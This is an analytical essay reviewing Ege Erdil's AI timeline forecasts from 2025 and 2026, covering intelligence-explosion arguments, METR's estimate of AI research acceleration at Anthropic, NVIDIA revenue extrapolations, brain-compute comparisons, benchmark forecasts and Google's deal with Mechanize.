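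Erdil described the three arguments as "not very strong". He thought an explosion was about as likely as not if all three failed, and gave it about a 10% chance overall of happening in the next decade. Those figures imply only about a 20% chance that all three fail, which is a lot of confidence in arguments he thought weak. That confidence makes more sense if any one of the arguments would be enough to prevent an explosion.

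### The case for broad automation

Erdil expected AI to speed up its own development eventually, through broad automation, in which AI does work across the whole economy and its owners reinvest the income in chips, power stations and factories. Compute and data would then grow along with research effort, so neither would become the bottleneck. This acceleration would come after AI had taken over much of the economy's work, so it can't be a reason to expect that takeover soon.

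Erdil and Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that people overrate research as a source of economic growth. They relied on growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. On official American figures for 1988 to 2022, private research and development contributed only about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Roughly half of the growth in output per hour came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment. Labour receives about 60% of American national income. Automating ordinary work therefore looks more valuable than automating research. Most research jobs also involve physical or organisational work that an AI limited to reasoning couldn't do.

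This is a good argument about where AI companies will earn their money. It bears less directly on the software loop, because an average over all private research is weak evidence of the returns to AI research. The 0.2 points also leave out much of what firms gain from each other's discoveries. AI could speed up AI research a great deal without adding much to measured output in the meantime.

Kokotajlo reverses Erdil's order of events. He told Patel that AI was slightly more likely than not to automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do to "melt away relatively quickly", so that AI could learn other jobs from little experience. In his view, the messiness of ordinary work is a problem for the automated researchers to solve. But they would have to solve it with the compute and real-world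 data available, so his reply works only if Erdil's second objection is wrong.

Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the feedback loop never became self-sustaining. Developers could make very fast progress for a few years without an intelligence explosion, which might matter almost as much as an explosion to anyone forecasting when AI will do all remote work.

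### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

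The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Without the unreleased models, the data could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check its conclusion.

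METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but this is the less well supported of its two estimates. METR had no decisive evidence for it, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An earlier near-doubling in the pace of progress has a different likely cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length.

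Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, as distinct from training. In the formula he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. He estimates that accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The argument depends on how much Anthropic's experimental compute actually grew, and an incentive to buy more is only indirect evidence of that.

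A month after METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with under 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks, though a reply there pointed out that the very strongest models may have used more compute. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that progress might keep speeding up without much larger training runs as AI takes on more of the research.

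Kaplan's account counts against Erdil's third objection. If software advances depended heavily on ever-larger training runs, Anthropic should have had trouble making so many at this scale. The account counts much less against the second objection, because Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can train modest models and still use enormous amounts of compute working out how to train them.

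### Why a twofold speed-up is not yet an explosion

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much growth in research labour METR's estimate implies. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if overall progress has doubled in speed, software progress must have sped up by more, perhaps two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research labour must have grown by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Sustaining the new pace as ideas get harder to find might take about ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR put little weight on them.

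Cotra's arithmetic gives some support to both sides. If labour really has risen tenfold and software progress has at least doubled, the strong-complements case in the table looks wrong, because it allows only a 1.8-fold rise. Davidson likewise takes METR's finding as evidence against the most extreme bottleneck. But the other two rows give 2.8 and 3.2, which are too close to tell apart at this stage. The difference becomes clear only when labour grows much further. A tenfold acceleration in software progress would take 100 times the original labour in the Cobb-Douglas case and about 800 times with an exponent of −0.2. A two- or threefold gain from ten times the labour is also the kind of small return Erdil had in mind when he said compute would limit progress.

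A single measurement of speed also can't show whether the speed-up is causing further speed-ups. An explosion requires each gain in software to produce a larger or faster one, with little help from extra chips. METR measured one company, mostly on tasks that a computer can grade, while that company's compute was still growing. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might come soon. METR found no serious bottleneck in the following 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson moved moderately towards expecting an explosion but was still unsure whether one would happen.

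The finding still surprised people, and not only sceptics. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the part due to AI at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the fastest of their forecasting models, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Erdil had forecast only that a tenfold speed-up was unlikely, so a twofold one does not refute his prediction, but it does make his second objection less secure than it was in 2025.

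### How Erdil's odds changed

In April 2025, Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would accelerate tenfold for at least a few consecutive months while compute stocks no more than doubled. In November 2026, he told Patel that an intelligence explosion was 10–20% likely over the next three years. This time he described it as a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude before fizzling out, with a roughly fixed pool of compute and real-world data. His example was ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold acceleration. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

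The later forecast is considerably more bullish than the first, although the two look similar. If the 10% had been spread evenly over the decade, about 3% would have fallen in any three years. The new figure is three to six times that, for an event that sounds at least as extreme. However, Erdil never said the risk was even, and "ten years of progress in six months or whatever" is a conversational example that is hard to score exactly. Patel's summary puts Erdil at around 20% for a third event, an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. No tenfold acceleration had happened by December 2026. The first forecast runs until April 2035 and the second until late 2029.

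## Erdil's AI timelines in 2025 and 2026

Erdil had rejected a software explosion as the likely route to AI taking over remote work, so in an April 2025 essay he estimated the timing mainly from revenue. His median was about 20 years. He also gave about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years, since revenue growth implied roughly that timeline if it never slowed.

### The revenue argument

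People who expect AI to automate work soon often argue that it has improved enormously in five years and can't have far left to go. Erdil asked which trend they were extending. No benchmark measures the ability to do remote jobs, and extending the trend in workers' share of American income would put automation a century or more away. He chose to extrapolate the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which reports its finances every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs.

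He then estimated the revenue that would correspond to automating all remote work. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces around a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives $30 trillion. Most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs, so Erdil lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

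NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter to January 2025, a rate of about $157 billion a year. That is seven doublings short of $20 trillion, and Erdil found that exponential growth would close the gap in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 NVIDIA's revenue had grown roughly linearly, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the annual rate. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil thought far too pessimistic. He expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling, compared with 50% under linear growth. He cited the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

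The table applies these rules to NVIDIA's revenue from January 2025. The middle row uses the same initial growth rate as an exponential that takes seven and a half years.

| Path of NVIDIA's revenue | Wait until $20 trillion a year | Implied revenue, quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | About 250 years | $74 billion |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | Roughly 30 years | About $95 billion |
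| Exponential | 7–8 years | $114–132 billion |

NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion for that quarter, so revenue has followed the exponential path, near its lower edge. Erdil had pointed to falling growth rates in NVIDIA's accounts as a sign of the slowdown to come. Growth kept falling at first, from 78% a year to 56% in mid-2025, but NVIDIA's *Revenue by Market Platform* shows it climbing back to 106% by July 2026. The company expects about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), which would be slightly below the slowest exponential path but still 91% more than a year earlier. The slowdown that Erdil expected to turn 8 years into 20 hasn't come so far, but seven quarters are too few to settle a forecast about decades, and revenue still has more than five doublings to go.

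The middle row also shows that Erdil's 20 years depends on more than his preferred curve. He correctly said that his conclusion that automation is decades away didn't depend on the exact 30%, but the date is very sensitive to that figure and to the $20 trillion. If $10 trillion were enough, the middle path would get there about ten years sooner, compared with only about a year sooner for the exponential path.

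The weakest step is using chip sales to measure automation. Companies buy chips for work they hope AI will do, so sales can soar in an investment boom while AI does few people's jobs. The threshold could also be much too high. It is based on the world spending as much on NVIDIA's chips as it now pays remote workers, but if AI does the work cheaply, prices will fall and full automation will need far less revenue. NVIDIA also has competitors. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power in a single quarter of 2026, reaching the capacity of two million NVIDIA H100 chips. NVIDIA's accounts are therefore rather weak evidence about when remote jobs will be automated, though they are good evidence that spending on AI has not slowed.

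### How much computing power remote work would take

Erdil also bases his 20-year timeline on a comparison with the human brain. AI still needs more data than people do to learn the same thing, so he expects it to need at least as much computation, at first, as the brains of the workers it replaces.

If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10^33 FLOP a year, or about 10^26 per second. At the 2023 paper's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, eight billion brains come to a little under 10^25. AI would therefore have roughly ten times the computing power of all humanity, and Erdil took this as a sensible default for when AI's work would become more economically important than people's. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together provided about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per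 second, equivalent to four million brains.

The comparison with all of humanity is hard to justify. Erdil's premise concerns people who do remote work, a minority who work only part of the week. If half a billion people did such work for 40 hours a week, their brains would supply about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP per second averaged over the whole week, around a seventieth of the figure for everyone. The estimate for a single brain could also be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, and nobody knows whether AI will use computation more or less efficiently than brains do.

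As with revenue, the argument from computing power supports Erdil's 20-year timeline only if growth slows. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed total grew as fast, it would pass 10^26 around 2036. That would take extraordinary spending, but $10 trillion a year looks less remote than it did. The world spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024, and by October 2026 NVIDIA's revenue was running at more than $460 billion a year.

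### Revenue per chip, and the cost of agents

Erdil argued against the view that AI would soon be vastly more productive than people by pointing to the industry's low revenue per chip. In early 2025 the AI industry took in perhaps the low tens of billions of dollars a year and ran on a few million H100 equivalents. That is about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent, close to world output per person. Revenue per H100 equivalent hadn't grown since the release of ChatGPT, although the models had improved enormously, and Erdil said he wouldn't be surprised if it fell by the end of the decade.

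Revenue per H100 equivalent seems to have risen instead. The combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold during 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of that year's forecasts. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, revenue per H100 equivalent nearly doubled, to roughly $19,000. This estimate is crude because it covers only three companies and the 2.5 figure is for sales rather than the installed stock. The remark about a fall covers the period to 2030, so it can't be judged yet, but the trend so far is against it. Earning $20 trillion a year would take two billion H100 equivalents at $10,000 of revenue each, but about one billion at $19,000, which would be reached nine months sooner at the current rate of growth.

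Erdil also expected AI to become slower and more expensive as people gave it longer tasks that require it to act independently. He noted that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. He seems to be right that long tasks slow models down, though how much depends on the model's design. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that delays grew with the square of the length of the text for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude 5. Those measurements don't test the claim that matters for timelines, which is that AI will lose most of its advantage in speed and cost over human workers.

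### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Erdil made forecasts that are easier to check in *AI progress is about to speed up*, an Epoch AI newsletter from early 2025. Developers had trained nearly every model since GPT-4 with a similar amount of compute, and he expected the next generation to use about ten times as much. If algorithms double in efficiency every five months, a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 17 months of algorithmic progress. Adding the ten months left in 2025 gave more than two years' worth of progress by the end of the year.

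Erdil's median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects, was 90%. The result was 80.9%. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, he forecast 75% and the result was 40.7%. One reason he overestimated both scores may be that training compute grew less than he expected. He had forecast about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a typical new model, but Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Claude Opus 4 at half that and Claude Sonnet 4 at a sixth, though both estimates are speculative.

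These mistakes are odd for someone with long timelines. The results come from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the median forecasts were 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 40% on FrontierMath, both lower than Erdil's. Epoch AI explains that forecasters can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how much progress remains. It calls this a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and whose median for AGI was then around 2031.

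Erdil discounts benchmarks because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. Evolution has optimised perception, movement and the pursuit of goals in changing circumstances for a very long time, but has had almost no time to optimise mathematical ability. On the podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he argued that the less people differ at a skill, the more evolution has optimised it. Improving chess programs from ordinary club level to world champion level took about 100,000 times as much computation, counting gains from better software. Human brains differ by far less than that, so evolution can't have done much to optimise chess ability. Almost everyone can use a fork or carry out a simple plan, which suggests that those skills will be harder for AI to match.

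Erdil therefore expected that by the end of 2025 agents would be able to book a restaurant reliably, or to find every small listed company with more than $10 million in cash. He expected them to fail at most new video games, at repairing a virtual machine's internet connection, and at changing the music in a video. Nobody seems to have run these exact tests. The nearest evidence is OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, where the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during the year. That fits the rapid improvement Erdil expected, but an agent that fails a quarter of simple tasks is not reliable. He also said AI would be unable to write a compiler for a language as complex as Rust. The C compiler that Cotra mentioned in March 2026 came soon after that forecast, but C is a much simpler language.

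Erdil forecast revenue better than the survey did. He expected OpenAI's revenue to be $4.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of $18 billion a year. The median survey respondent expected $16 billion from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, and the three reached $30.4 billion. Revenue, the measure Erdil trusts most, was therefore higher in 2025 than people with much shorter timelines than his had expected. The benchmarks he distrusts rose less than he had forecast.

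### Why Erdil gave several dates in 2025

The dates Erdil forecast in the first months of 2025 seem to span 15 years, in large part because they refer to different events.

| Source | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, early 2025 | AI could do any job that people can do remotely | About 2055 |
| The same podcast | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years running | About 2060 |
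| Patel's podcast, April 2025 | AI can replace remote workers at "literally everything" | About 2045 |
| *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055–2060 for US economic growth above 5%, which is a later event than AI being able to do remote jobs. The "30 years" that people associate with Patel's podcast came from Patel, who used it in a question and a chapter title after Erdil said "around 2045".

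However, different definitions can't explain why Erdil's date for remote work fell from 2055 to 2045. If anything, automating all remote work is more demanding than having AI that could do it, so the later statement should have had the later date. Either Erdil changed his mind within a few months or his estimates were quite noisy. Both are probably true, since he had described his 2023 median as a matter of intuition.

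A median of 2045 also allowed for much earlier dates. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 10% or more. He reasoned that developers already had enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match a human brain, and lacked only the right learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 FLOP. Researchers had used perhaps 10^30 at most, and Erdil expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 orders of magnitude between those figures, covering three of them gives a 20% chance of success, which he halved to allow for errors in the model. The calculation treats research as something like a blind search, so it is hard to put much weight on the result. But it shows that Erdil was not simply extrapolating from the weaknesses of current models.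 In the same essay he criticised the economist Daron Acemoglu for using those weaknesses to estimate that AI would add only 0.7% to output over ten years.

### Mechanize and Google

Mechanize, the company Erdil founded with Besiroglu and Barnett, worked on the abilities he thought AI lacked. It sold training environments for coding agents. Each environment consists of an instruction, a working codebase and a grader, which is a program that decides whether the agent has done the job. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), one engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly making the grader fair and hard to cheat. AI developers use the environments to train and test models. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Mechanize also published a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write an emulator from scratch for the Game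 Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

Critics objected that people who had studied AI's arrival as neutral researchers were now trying to speed it up. The founders answered that full automation was coming anyway, and that having it sooner would make people much richer.

In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was in talks on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to recruit part of the Mechanize team and license the company's technology. Mechanize would remain independent and could still license the technology to others. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reported in September that Google had completed the hiring. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him at Google DeepMind from August, more than ten engineers had reportedly followed, and Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. The September report gives neither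 a final price nor the terms of any licence.

### The 2040 median and the predictions for 2027

Patel's summary of the November 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo gives Erdil's median for "full automation" as 2040, five years earlier than the median Erdil gave in April 2025. The summary doesn't specify whether "full automation" covers all work or only remote work. If it includes physical jobs, Erdil's timeline has shortened by more than five years, because he had previously expected those jobs to be automated later than remote ones.

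He also made two predictions for 2027. One is that AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be a big change from the spring of 2025. In March Erdil wrote that robotics had no good benchmarks and that existing systems would do very badly on one, and in April he told Patel that he couldn't ask Claude to pick up a cup and move it. Folding laundry is harder than moving a cup because cloth changes shape when handled. The prediction specifies a speed but no success rate, so it would be hard to score if a robot folded as fast as a person but failed on one shirt in four.

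The other prediction is that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. If the prediction is taken literally, a single game that AI can't finish would make it wrong, so a fair test would use a random sample of new releases. It is still a striking prediction from Erdil, who told Patel in April 2025 that AI seemed "very far" from being able to play an unfamiliar game from Steam. Besiroglu said that seeing AI finish one would be a substantial reason to change his mind. In 2023, Erdil had treated AI quickly mastering an unfamiliar shooter as a reason for much shorter timelines. He now expects AI to beat any game on Steam within about a year, and still expects full automation 13 years after that.
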